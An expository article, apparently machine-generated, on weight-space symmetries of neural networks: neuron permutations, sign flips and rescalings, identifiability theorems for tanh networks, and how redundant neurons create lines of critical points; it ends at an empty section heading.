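# Weight-space symmetries in neural networks, from neuron permutations to the gauge groups of Transformers

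## How different weights can compute the same function

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, and training searches for values that make the function useful. Two networks can have very different values and still compute the same function. For instance, swapping two neurons together with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. An invertible change of the weights that preserves the network's function is called a weight-space symmetry, or parameter-space symmetry. Researchers began to catalogue these symmetries around 1990 for small networks, and the catalogue now includes symmetries of the attention layers in Transformers, the networks behind current language models. Anyone who compares, averages or interprets networks through their weights has to know which differences in the weights affect the function.

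### One hidden layer, written out

The simplest network that shows the effect is feedforward, meaning that signals run one way from input to output. It has one input number x, one layer of h hidden neurons and one output number. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by an incoming weight b, adds a bias c, and passes the result through a fixed function, the activation function. The output adds up the neurons' results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight a, plus an output bias d. If the activation is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1), the formula is

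f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h).

Farrugia-Roberts (2023) studies this network in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. The network has 3h + 1 adjustable numbers, so each setting of them is a point in a space of 3h + 1 dimensions, called the parameter space or weight space. The realization map takes each point to the function of x that the formula gives with those weights. Two points are functionally equivalent if their functions agree at every x.

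A network with two hidden neurons can compute 3 tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(x) with weights (a₁, b₁, c₁, a₂, b₂, c₂, d) = (3, 2, 1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Swapping the two neurons gives (−1, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0), a point six units away in weight space. The network now computes −tanh(x) + 3 tanh(2x + 1), which is the same sum in the other order. This permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, as long as both neurons use the same one.

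A sign flip depends on tanh being an odd function. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the term 3 tanh(2x + 1) equals −3 tanh(−2x − 1), so the first neuron's weights can change from (3, 2, 1) to (−3, −2, −1) without changing the function. Each of the two neurons can be flipped or not, and they can be placed in either order, which gives eight settings of the seven weights. A theorem that Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 implies that no other setting computes the same function, provided neither neuron is redundant.

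Now replace tanh by the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z), known as ReLU. The sign flip fails: at x = 1 the term 3 relu(2x + 1) is 9, while −3 relu(−2x − 1) is 0. ReLU has a different property, relu(αz) = α relu(z) for any positive α. Halve the neuron's incoming weight and bias, double its outgoing weight, and

3 relu(2x + 1) = 6 relu(x + 0.5).

Any positive factor α works in place of two. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form of the rescaling symmetry for neurons with any number of inputs. The symmetry multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and divides its outgoing weights by α. Because α can vary smoothly, the equivalent settings of one ReLU neuron form a curve, whereas those of a tanh neuron are only two isolated points.

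Without any activation function the freedom grows again. The hidden neurons now produce 2x + 1 and x, and the output is 3(2x + 1) − x = 5x + 3. Add the second hidden value to the first, so that the pair becomes 3x + 1 and x, and change the outgoing weights from (3, −1) to (3, −4). The output is 3(3x + 1) − 4x, again 5x + 3. In matrix form the network is W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and any invertible matrix g can go in between the layers as long as its inverse follows:

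W₂g⁻¹(gW₁x + gb₁) + b₂ = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

An individual hidden neuron in such a network has no meaning of its own, because g can mix it arbitrarily with the others. The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) compares this to the "rotation problem" of factor analysis in statistics. It argues that if nonlinear networks had the same freedom, that would be a good reason not to interpret single units as detectors of single features.

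One rule gives symmetries of tanh, ReLU and linear networks. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), states it for an activation σ applied to the whole hidden layer. If transforming σ's input by a matrix g has the same effect as transforming its output by some matrix ρ(g), then applying g to the incoming weights and biases and the inverse of ρ(g) to the outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. The rule allows neuron swaps and sign flips for tanh, neuron swaps and positive rescalings for ReLU, and every invertible matrix for a linear network.

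### Groups, orbits and fibres

Making two swaps in a row leaves the function unchanged, and so does undoing a swap. A set of changes is a group if combining any two of them, or undoing any one, gives another change in the set. The formal definition also requires a change that does nothing, and associativity, which means that when three changes are combined in order, it doesn't matter whether the first two or the last two are combined first. The invertible n-by-n matrices form the group GL(n), which comes up again in the attention layers of Transformers.

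Zhao and colleagues define a functional symmetry of a network as a group acting on its parameter space such that f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every g in the group, every weight setting θ and every input x. Because the equality must hold for every θ, two particular settings that happen to compute the same function are not enough to establish a symmetry. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, uses the term more broadly, counting any equivalence between two settings as a symmetry, whether or not it comes from a group.

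The orbit of a weight setting contains everything that a given group can reach from it. The fibre contains every setting that computes the same function, however one gets there. An orbit therefore always lies inside a fibre, and the hard part is to find out whether it fills it. For the weights (3, 2, 1, −1, 1, 0, 0) the picture depends on the activation:

| Activation | Known symmetries | Orbit | Functional dimension |
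|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | swaps, sign flips | 8 isolated points | 7 |
| ReLU | swaps, positive rescalings | 2 separate surfaces, each 2-dimensional | 5 |
| none | all of GL(2) | a 4-dimensional set | 2 |

Functional dimension is the number of independent directions in which a small change of the weights changes the function (formally, the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the realization map). If the known symmetries account for every small weight change near a point that preserves the function, the dimension of the orbit and the functional dimension should add up to seven, the number of weights. They do for tanh and ReLU. For the linear network they add up to six, with a functional dimension of two because a straight line has only a slope and an intercept. The missing direction adds t to the first neuron's bias and subtracts 3t from the output bias. This preserves the function, but no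 matrix g produces it, because g does not change the output bias.

A symmetry group is complete, or maximal, when its orbits fill the fibres. GL(2) is thus not complete for this little linear network with biases. Equivalences that the known symmetries do not explain are hidden symmetries, a term that Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, use for whatever permutation and rescaling leave over. A small one is

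relu(x + 1) − relu(x) = 1 + relu(−x − 1) − relu(−x).

Both sides are 0 up to x = −1, rise to 1 at x = 0 and stay there. Yet swapping or rescaling neurons cannot turn the left side into the right, because neither changes the output bias, which is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The example uses the identity relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, from which Ramakrishnan builds a similar example with three neurons and two inputs.

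That equivalence requires the two slopes to cancel exactly, so a small change to one outgoing weight destroys it. Theorems in this field therefore tend to be about generic weights. A generic property holds for all weight settings except a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) instead describes its generic settings as an open and dense set, meaning that there are generic settings arbitrarily close to any point and that small enough changes to a generic setting keep it generic. Taken alone, that is a weaker guarantee, since an open dense set can still leave out a set of positive volume. Neither definition guarantees that trained weights are generic, because training is not a random draw. Farrugia-Roberts argues that learning may favour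 the exceptional settings, those with redundant neurons, because they are simpler solutions.

### Counting the copies

A tanh network with one hidden layer of H neurons has 2^H × H! equivalent weight settings if no neuron is redundant, because the neurons can be ordered in H! ways and their signs combined in 2^H ways. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999), a textbook on feedforward networks, gives the total for ten neurons as about 3.7 billion. With several hidden layers, the counts for the layers multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts permutations alone and reports 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons and 10^55109 for ResNet50, an image classifier. For comparison, it puts the number of atoms in the observable universe at 10^82.

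Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen's *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (1993) shows that all copies of an optimal weight setting of a tanh network lie on one sphere. In the example, the sphere's radius is 4 because the squares of the seven weights sum to 16, and neither a swap nor a sign flip changes that sum. The paper also derives equations for a wedge-shaped region that fills a tiny fraction of weight space but is enough to search.

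Reed and Marks argue that searching only one wedge saves little. A single wedge is still huge, and because the wedges are identical, a method that follows the local slope gains nothing by staying in one. Gradient descent, the standard training method, stays in its starting wedge anyway. The one gain they report is for simulated annealing, a random search method, which took about half as long on a toy logic problem when confined to one wedge. A number like 10^55109 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that permutations make training easier or harder.

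### Existence, completeness and relevance

A few lines of algebra are enough to prove that a symmetry exists. Proving that a list of symmetries is complete takes a theorem about every weight setting, or every generic one, and each architecture needs its own theorem. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) points out that most architectures still lack one. Whether the symmetries matter for trained networks is largely an empirical question, and even a complete list could turn out to have little bearing on how networks learn.

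The kind of symmetry relating two networks affects how they train. If they differ only by a swap of neurons, their gradients differ by the same swap, so ordinary gradient descent on the same data keeps them identical up to that swap. Networks that differ by a rescaling drift apart, as the ReLU neuron from above shows. Suppose we train 3 relu(2x + 1) and 6 relu(x + 0.5) on the single input x = 1, adjusting only the neuron's own three weights. The squared length of the output's gradient is 27 for the first and 74.25 for the second. With the same small learning rate, the first step moves the second network's output 2.75 times as far, so the two no longer compute the same function.

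### Symmetries of the data, and symmetries that hold only in part

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "symmetry" to mean a transformation of the inputs rather than the weights. For example, a picture of a cat shifted to the left is still a picture of a cat, and engineers build networks that respect this. An input symmetry is a property of the task or of one particular function, whereas a weight symmetry holds for every function the architecture can compute. The two can interact. Zhao and colleagues describe how, in two-layer ReLU networks trained on symmetric data, gradient descent preserves the data's symmetry in the weights if the initial weights share it. For a metanetwork, which takes the weights of other networks as its input, the weight symmetries of those networks are input symmetries.

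The survey also sorts weight symmetries by how much they preserve. A strict symmetry preserves the network's output on every input. A loss symmetry preserves only the loss, the quantity minimized in training, and may change the function. For example, if the loss depends only on the inner products between a linear network's outputs, rotating all the outputs together changes them but not the loss. A distribution symmetry is looser still and preserves only an average over the data. Every strict symmetry is also a loss symmetry and a distribution symmetry, but the converse is false.

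Data-dependent symmetries preserve a network's output on a chosen set of inputs, but not necessarily elsewhere. For example, 3 tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(x) can be changed to 4 tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(x + 1) without affecting the output at x = 0. The changes to the two neurons cancel there, and both networks give 3 tanh(1), about 2.28. At x = 1, the original network gives 2.22 and the altered one gives 3.02.

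In 2025 the survey listed it as unknown whether such symmetries exist for more than one input at a time. Zhao, Walters and colleagues have since written down an explicit family. With k inputs and more than k hidden neurons, one picks k neurons as compensators, changes the others freely, and solves a linear equation for the compensators' outgoing weights. The equation has a solution whenever the compensators' activations on the k inputs form an invertible matrix. They also trained a small network to find such changes in Pythia-1B, an open language model. On a fixed text of 16 tokens, the learned change disturbed the model's output about 129 times less than a random change of similar size, and without the compensation the disturbance was 49 times larger. The edit was a median of 0.069% of the selected weights, and it preserved the output only approximately. In a small sigmoid network they also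 tested fresh inputs, and similar changes altered the output much more on these than on the inputs they were built for. Such results apply to a network on a particular batch of data, and they do not enlarge the fibre.

### From 1990 to the present

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the permutation symmetries in 1990 and asked whether any other changes to the weights leave a network's function unchanged. For tanh networks, Sussmann's theorem soon answered this for one hidden layer, and *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) treated any number of layers. Interest revived around 2015, when several groups designed training methods for ReLU networks that rescaling does not affect. From about 2020, experimenters permuted the neurons of one trained network to line them up with those of another, and Ainsworth and colleagues used this in 2022 to merge separately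 trained image classifiers. Since 2024, much of the new work has concerned attention layers, whose symmetries include continuous groups of matrices like those of the linear network. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) returns to the older permutation and rescaling symmetries, using them to tighten bounds on how rich a class of functions a ReLU network can represent.

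## Proofs that a sigmoid network's function determines its weights

In 1990 Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether neuron swaps and sign flips are the only changes to the weights that leave a tanh network's function unchanged. His question could be about rules that apply to the whole of weight space, such as "swap the first two neurons, whatever their weights are". It could also be about pairs of weight settings, and whether some combination of swaps and flips must turn one into the other if both give the same function. An answer for pairs is more useful, since someone comparing two networks starts with two specific settings of the weights. Specialists call a network's weights identifiable in this second sense. By 1994 mathematicians had answered both versions of the question, though each answer had exceptions.

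### Mirrors in weight space

Swaps and flips are reflections, or combinations of them, as Chen and Hecht-Nielsen (1991) observed in *On the geometry of feedforward neural network weight spaces*. The incoming weights of the previous section's network, 3 tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(x), are b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1, which we can plot as the point (2, 1). Swapping the neurons reflects this point across the diagonal b₁ = b₂, and flipping the first neuron reflects it across the vertical axis. The lines of reflection are the two axes and the two diagonals, which divide the plane into eight 45-degree wedges. Each wedge contains one of the network's eight equivalent settings, so a search restricted to the wedge b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ 0 still covers every function the network can represent.

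Two years later Chen and colleagues identified the group. Each hidden layer contributes a Weyl group, a type of finite reflection group known from the theory of continuous symmetries. For a layer of H neurons, it is the symmetry group of an H-dimensional cube, which for two neurons is a square with eight symmetries. Swaps and flips in one layer do not affect those in another, so the group of the whole network is the direct product of the layers' groups. Identifying the group was useful because the equations for the wedge follow from the known theory of Weyl groups.

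The wedges are also useful in statistics. If someone trains one architecture twenty times, the distances between the weight vectors don't reliably show how many different solutions came out, because the same solution can appear in any wedge. Rüger and Ossen (1996), in *Clustering in weight space of feedforward nets*, gave an algorithm that moves every weight vector to its copy in one fixed region, where cluster analysis can then be run. In their 1997 version, as Farrugia-Roberts describes it, the algorithm negates each hidden neuron's weights where necessary to make its bias positive, then sorts each layer's neurons by bias.

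Near the mirrors, this canonical form can move similar weights far apart. The neurons −tanh(x + 0.01) and −tanh(x − 0.01) compute nearly the same function, and their weights, (−1, 1, 0.01) and (−1, 1, −0.01), are only 0.02 apart. The procedure leaves the first unchanged but turns the second into (1, −1, 0.01), which increases the distance to 2.83. If the bias is exactly zero, as in −tanh(x), the procedure doesn't determine the sign. Farrugia-Roberts's own algorithm, for one hidden layer, instead uses the sign of the incoming weight, which is never zero once the algorithm has removed the redundant neurons. It uses the bias only to break ties in the sorting.

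Chen and colleagues answered the version of Hecht-Nielsen's question about rules. They proved that swaps and flips generate every analytic transformation of weight space that preserves the function of a multi-layer tanh network. Analytic means that a power series describes the transformation near each point, so its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Without that restriction the statement is false. Consider the rule "if the first neuron's outgoing weight is exactly 0, add 1 to its bias, and otherwise do nothing". It is invertible and preserves every function, yet no combination of swaps and flips produces it. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because it is discontinuous, changing the bias when the outgoing weight is 0 but not when it is 0.000001. Excluding such rules is reasonable when studying the overall shape of weight space, but it leaves open whether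 two particular weight settings could give the same function without being related by swaps and flips.

### Sussmann's theorem for one hidden layer

Héctor Sussmann answered the question about pairs in 1992, for tanh networks with one hidden layer. His theorem is about irreducible weight settings. In the notation of the previous section, where neuron i contributes aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ), a setting is reducible if at least one of these holds:

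- aᵢ = 0 for some neuron. Its output goes nowhere, so its incoming weight and bias can take any values.
- bᵢ = 0 for some neuron. It contributes the constant aᵢ tanh(cᵢ), and the output bias d can make up for any change to aᵢ or cᵢ.
- (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (bⱼ, cⱼ) for two neurons. They compute the same thing, and only the sum aᵢ + aⱼ affects the output.
- (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (−bⱼ, −cⱼ) for two neurons. Because tanh is odd, one neuron computes the negative of the other, and only the difference aᵢ − aⱼ affects the output.

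In all four cases the weights can change continuously without changing the function. Swaps and flips reach only finitely many settings, so the theorem would be false if any of the four exclusions were dropped. Sussmann proved that if two irreducible settings compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden neurons, and swaps and flips turn one into the other. He also showed that a setting is reducible exactly when some network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function.

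If two networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of terms a tanh(bx + c) that equals a constant. If nothing is left after merging the terms whose b and c are equal or opposite, the two networks have the same neurons up to order and sign. Otherwise, the remaining terms form an irreducible network with a constant output. The main step of the proof is to show, from the properties of tanh, that no such network exists.

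Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, prove that a weighted sum of an irreducible network's tanh neurons is not constant by letting the input be a complex number. Tanh is finite on the real line but goes to infinity at ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2, ±5iπ/2 and so on, which are called its poles. The poles of tanh(bz + c) lie on the vertical line with real part −c/b, spaced π/|b| apart, and the ones nearest the real axis are at height π/(2|b|). Among the neurons with poles on a given line, the one with the largest |b| therefore has a pole nearer the real axis than any other neuron's, unless another neuron has the same |b|. That neuron would also have the same c/b, so its b and c would either both equal those of the first or both be their negatives, which irreducibility forbids. No other term can cancel this pole, so the sum has a pole and cannot be constant.

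The same picture shows how to recover a small network's weights from its function. The poles of 3 tanh(2z + 1) − tanh(z) lie on two vertical lines. On the line with real part −0.5, the spacing is π/2, so |b| = 2, and the line's position gives c/b = 0.5. Near each pole p on this line, the function behaves like 1.5/(z − p), and the coefficient 1.5 is a/b. So the neuron's weights (a, b, c) are (3, 2, 1) or (−3, −2, −1). On the line with real part 0, the spacing is π and the coefficient is −1, which gives (−1, 1, 0) or (1, −1, 0). One value of the function then fixes the output bias. The only remaining ambiguities are the sign of each neuron and the order of the two neurons, which correspond to the flips and the swap.

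### Many layers: reading a network off its singularities

Complex inputs also work for deep networks. Fefferman and Markel sketched the argument in 1993, and Charles Fefferman published the full proof a year later in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. Their networks use tanh(x/2), including at the output layer, which affects the constants below but not the reasoning. They first set all inputs except one to zero and look at a single output, so that the network becomes a function of one variable t, and then let t be complex.

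As before, the poles of each first-layer neuron form an arithmetic progression, meaning they are equally spaced along a line. Near a pole t₀, the neuron's output behaves like λ/(t − t₀) for some number λ, so it grows without limit as t approaches t₀. A second-layer neuron multiplies this output by a weight w, adds terms that stay finite, and applies tanh. As t approaches t₀, the argument of this tanh goes to infinity and can pass through infinitely many of the poles of tanh on the way. The poles of the second layer therefore accumulate at every pole of a first-layer neuron.

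The function tanh(tanh(z)) is an example. The inner tanh has a pole at iπ/2. On both sides of it, the outer tanh has poles at distances of about 0.567, 0.209, 0.127, 0.091 and so on towards zero. The reciprocals of these distances are 1.764, 4.782, 7.896 and 11.026, and the gaps between them, 3.018, 3.114 and 3.130, approach π. With a weight w between the two neurons, the gaps would approach π/|w|, so the spacing of the poles determines |w|.

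A third layer repeats the pattern. Its poles pile up at those of the second layer, which in turn pile up at those of the first. Fefferman and Markel made the nesting into a procedure. Write Sing(0) for the set of all singularities of the output function, Sing(1) for the points at which Sing(0) accumulates, Sing(2) for the points at which Sing(1) accumulates, and so on. Each step removes the poles of the last remaining layer. The network then comes apart as follows:

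1. Count the steps until the set is empty. This is the depth, with the output layer included.
2. Take the last set that is not empty. It consists of the first layer's poles, and so is a union of arithmetic progressions. The number of progressions is the number of first-layer neurons, and the spacing and position of each give that neuron's weight and bias up to a sign.
3. Go back one set and zoom in on a first-layer pole t₀ by plotting λ/(t − t₀) in place of t. The number λ follows from what step 2 found. The crowd of points around t₀ spreads out into sequences that come closer and closer to arithmetic progressions, one for each second-layer neuron, and their spacings give the connecting weights up to sign.
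4. Work out the biases, which takes more effort, and repeat for the next layer.

The sets depend only on the output function, so two networks with the same output function have the same sets. The procedure therefore returns the same depth, widths, weights and biases for both, up to swaps and sign flips of hidden neurons. Unlike Sussmann's theorem, this result does not assume that the number of layers is known.

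Step 2 has a gap, however: a union of progressions may split in more than one way. Fefferman and Markel give the example of the odd integers and the even integers. Together they make up all the integers, so an observer who sees poles at all the integers cannot tell whether two neurons produced them or only one. The integers together with the multiples of √2 cause no such trouble, and it is easy to pick the two progressions apart. This is how irrational numbers enter a theorem about neural networks. The theorem holds for networks that satisfy these conditions:

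- Every weight is nonzero.
- Every bias is nonzero, and no two biases in the same layer have the same absolute value.
- If one neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction p/q with q between 1 and 100D², where D is the number of neurons in that next layer.

For a layer of ten neurons, the last condition rules out ratios equal to fractions with denominators up to 10,000. The limit on the denominator q matters because computers store weights as rational numbers, so a ban on all rational ratios would exclude every network stored on a computer.

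Two neurons in the same layer may have a pole at the same point, and their contributions to the next layer may cancel there, so that the singularity disappears from the output. Fefferman and Markel note that this is hardly typical but that their hypotheses allow it. The description of the singular sets in the steps above is therefore not quite exact. In step 3, for example, the points around t₀ need not be the exact union of the sequences, only what Fefferman and Markel call an "approximate union".

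Fefferman's conditions exclude only a set of weights of measure zero, so a random draw satisfies them with probability one. But the network 3 tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(x) has a bias of 0 and incoming weights in the ratio 2 to 1, both of which the conditions forbid, although Sussmann's theorem covers it. A network whose layers store their weights as 8-bit integers times a common scale breaks the conditions in every layer with two or more neurons, because its weight ratios have denominators of at most 128 and the conditions rule out denominators up to 400 even for two neurons. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) object that practitioners would hardly call networks that meet the conditions generic, since these must be fully connected and have no zero biases. They point out that Fefferman chose the conditions because his proof technique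 needed them. Fefferman and Markel wrote that it would be interesting to find minimal hypotheses and to study activations other than tanh.

### Other activations

For the logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the other classic sigmoid, the extension is easy. It is a shifted and rescaled tanh, with s(−z) = 1 − s(z) in place of oddness, and so

a s(bx + c) = a − a s(−bx − c).

Reed and Marks note that flipping the signs of a neuron's weights and bias still preserves the network's function if one adds a, the neuron's original outgoing weight, to the bias of the neuron that receives its signal. Otherwise, the symmetries are the same as for tanh.

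In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag identified the property of tanh that makes Sussmann's theorem true, which they call the independence property. An activation σ has this property if the constant function 1 and any finite number of functions σ(bx + β), with b nonzero and no two pairs (b, β) equal or opposite, are linearly independent. This means that no weighted sum of them is zero everywhere unless all the coefficients are zero. The pole argument established this for tanh. Uniqueness for one hidden layer follows from this property by the subtraction described above.

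Albertini and Sontag studied recurrent networks, in which a state vector x becomes σ(Ax + Bu) at each time step, where u is the current input, and the output is Cx. If σ were the identity, any invertible matrix T could mix the coordinates of x without changing the network's function, as in the linear network of the previous section, and the symmetry group would be the continuous group GL(n). They prove that for an odd σ with the independence property, the symmetry group is finite and contains only the matrices that permute the coordinates and change some of their signs.

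Their theorem requires that no row of B is zero and that no two rows are equal or opposite, much like Sussmann's conditions. It also requires observability, meaning that for any two different starting states some input makes the outputs differ. They show that observability is necessary. If two starting states were indistinguishable, the same network would give identical outputs from both, but the only permissible T that leaves B unchanged is the identity, which does not turn one state into the other. A companion paper, *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), treats feedback networks in continuous time, again under weak genericity assumptions.

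Two other approaches from those years are limited to networks with a single hidden layer. Kurková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, characterize, for a quite general activation, which pairs of weight vectors give the same function. Helmke and Williamson (1992), in *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, translate networks with almost any analytic activation into rational functions (quotients of polynomials) and solve the uniqueness problem in that form.

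For deep networks, progress on Fefferman's two wishes came only in 2019. Vlačić and Bölcskei started from the weakest condition that could suffice, which they call no clones: no two neurons in a layer have the same bias and the same incoming weights. Without this condition, uniqueness fails for every activation, because shifting outgoing weight from one clone to the other leaves the network's function unchanged. They then constructed activations for which the condition is enough at any depth. Such activations exist within any chosen distance of tanh, the logistic function, the arctangent and several others. But they are artificial, and the paper proves no uniqueness theorem for an activation chosen in advance.

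The construction has an odd consequence. One of the functions that it can approximate is the clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), which satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1).

We can use this identity to replace one neuron with two, then one of those with two more, and so on, which gives infinitely many networks with the same function. Yet there are activations arbitrarily close to ρ for which the function determines the network up to the order of its neurons, a discontinuity that Vlačić and Bölcskei point out. Since networks can be identifiable with one activation and not with another whose graph looks the same, identifiability alone implies little about how different the functions of two networks are in practice.

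### The tanh case without Fefferman's conditions

In 2020 Vlačić and Bölcskei settled the question for tanh itself by reducing it to whether a null network exists, meaning an irreducible network that contains neurons but outputs zero for every input. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, and the identities that their activation satisfies, such as tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), do not turn one into the other, then one can build a null network from the two. Conversely, if a null network exists, uniqueness fails. They compare this to linear algebra, where an equation has at most one solution exactly when the matrix sends only the zero vector to zero.

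Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that no null network exists for tanh. Like Fefferman, they study poles, but he needed to separate every progression from the others, while they only need some poles to survive all cancellations. To show that some do, they measure how densely the poles of different neurons overlap along a line. If the poles of two neurons coincide with positive density, the ratio of the weights involved must be rational, and the two functions agree so closely that irreducibility is enough to finish the argument. They reduce networks with several inputs to the one-input case by fixing the other inputs one at a time at well-chosen values.

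The resulting theorem covers every tanh network in which each neuron has a path to an output and no two neurons with the same sources have incoming weights and biases that are equal or opposite. Biases may be zero, connections may be missing or skip layers, and the ratios of weights may be any fractions. These conditions cannot be weakened, because a neuron without a path to an output can have any weights without changing the function, and the outgoing weights of two neurons with equal or opposite inputs can be divided between them in infinitely many ways. The theorem also holds for a family of activations built from shifted copies of tanh, some of which satisfy more complicated identities. It does not hold for ReLU, which has irreducible null networks and needs different proofs.

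### Exact functions, finite data and training

All these theorems assume exact knowledge of the function on its whole domain. In their poster at the 1993 conference, Fefferman and Markel describe the network as a black box and state that someone who can feed it any inputs and observe the outputs has enough information, in principle, to determine the network. The outputs on a short interval would also be enough in principle, because an analytic function's values there determine its values everywhere, including at complex inputs. In practice, the slightest error in those outputs can ruin the extrapolation.

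The networks 100 tanh(0.01x) and 50 tanh(0.02x) are both nearly equal to x between x = −1 and x = 1, where they differ by at most about 0.0001. Yet their outgoing weights differ by 50, and neither a swap nor a flip turns one into the other. The theorem relies on their poles to distinguish them, but the nearest poles are at ±157i and ±79i, far from the interval where anyone would have measured the outputs. So the function does determine the weights of these networks, but weights that are far apart can give nearly the same function. None of the theorems bounds how far apart the weights of two nearly equal functions can be.

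Finite data constrains the weights even less, as the data-dependent symmetries of the previous section illustrate. With seven weights and three training examples, one would expect a four-dimensional set of perfect fits. Vlačić and Bölcskei note that the non-uniqueness can only be richer on a subset of the inputs than on all of them. They do not give a method for finding the weights from the function. Fefferman's procedure is explicit, but it requires the function's singularities rather than a table of outputs.

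The theorems imply very little about training. They assume that two networks compute exactly the same function, but two training runs nearly always end in functions that differ, however slightly. One has to measure whether the weights of two such networks are close after a suitable reordering of neurons.

The proofs bear on training in one respect, the shape of the error surface around a minimum. For tanh, the settings equivalent to an irreducible one are isolated points, so no path of equivalent settings runs through an irreducible minimum. *In almost all shallow analytic neural network optimization landscapes* (Benning and Dereich, 2025) proves a stronger property for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation, trained on regression problems with mean squared error. In almost all the landscapes it covers, the error surface is strongly convex around every efficient minimum,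 meaning one with no superfluous neurons, so it curves upwards in every direction. A superfluous neuron prevents this because its weights can vary along one of Sussmann's four exceptions without changing the error.

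## Redundant neurons and the connected sets of equivalent weights they create

Sussmann's theorem does not cover reducible weights, at which some neuron has no effect on the output, is constant, or copies another neuron (up to sign). The weights equivalent to a reducible setting form lines, planes and curved surfaces. Reducible weights have measure zero, but a network with more neurons than a function needs can compute that function only with reducible weights.

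### Two neurons doing the work of one

One hidden neuron is enough for the function 3 tanh(2x + 1). If a network has two, and both have incoming weight 2 and bias 1, its output is

a₁ tanh(2x + 1) + a₂ tanh(2x + 1) = (a₁ + a₂) tanh(2x + 1).

Only the sum of the outgoing weights affects the function. The pairs (3, 0), (1, 2) and (100, −97) all give the same function, as does every other point on the line a₁ + a₂ = 3.

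Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, describe three ways to add a neuron to a tanh network without changing its function. For the example, the added neuron can be:

- idle (a₂ = 0), which gives a plane of equivalent settings with b₂ and c₂ as coordinates.
- constant (b₂ = 0), which gives the curved surface d = −a₂ tanh(c₂).
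- a copy of the first neuron, which gives the line above.

These pieces, together with their images under swaps and sign flips, make up the whole fibre. The line of copies meets the plane of idle second neurons at a₂ = 0 and the plane of idle first neurons at a₁ = 0. Moving along the line from the first of these planes to the second transfers the outgoing weight from the first neuron to the second without changing the function, so a path of equivalent weights now connects the two settings that differ by a swap.

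### From one minimum to a line of critical points

Gradient descent can stall at any critical point, a point where the error has zero slope in every direction. Some critical points are minima, and others are saddles, from which the error rises in some directions and falls in others.

Suppose a small network is at a minimum of its error. For a neuron with outgoing weight v, the slope of the error with respect to v is a sum over the training data, and the slope with respect to the incoming weights is v times a second such sum. Both slopes are zero at the minimum, so both sums are zero if v is nonzero. If the neuron is split into two copies with the same incoming weights and with outgoing weights sv and (1 − s)v, every slope is still zero, because the sums depend only on the network's outputs and the neuron's incoming weights, which the split doesn't change. This is true for any s, so the single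 minimum of the small network becomes a line of critical points in the larger one.

An idle neuron with arbitrary incoming weights usually does not give a critical point, because the first sum need not be zero for those weights. The exception is an idle neuron whose incoming weights are all zero, and Fukumizu and Amari prove that critical points of this kind are always saddles.

Whether a point on the line of copies is a local minimum or a saddle depends on how the error changes when the two copies move apart. In those directions, the error's curvature is s(1 − s) times a matrix that depends on the data and on the small network's remaining errors. If that matrix is positive definite, the points with s between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles. If it is negative definite, the minima and saddles swap places, and if it has eigenvalues of both signs, the whole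 line consists of saddles. Minima and saddles can therefore lie on the same line and compute the same function.

Fukumizu and Amari proposed this as a cause of plateaus, long stretches of training in which the error hardly falls. Training that uses one example at a time drifts randomly along the segment of minima until it reaches the saddles, where it escapes. In a simulation with three tanh neurons and two inputs, they started training close to such a minimum. The error stayed nearly flat for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped steeply. They had searched for training data that made the matrix definite, so the run shows that this mechanism can cause a plateau, but not how often it does.

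Their theorems are for networks with one output. In *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) extended the analysis to several outputs, where copying a neuron turns a minimum into a saddle under fairly mild conditions. In ReLU networks, however, they found that a minimum always remains a minimum if the added neurons are inactive on all the training data. A ReLU neuron whose total input is negative on every training example stays inactive after a small change to its weights, so such a change cannot lower the error.

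### Paths between permuted minima

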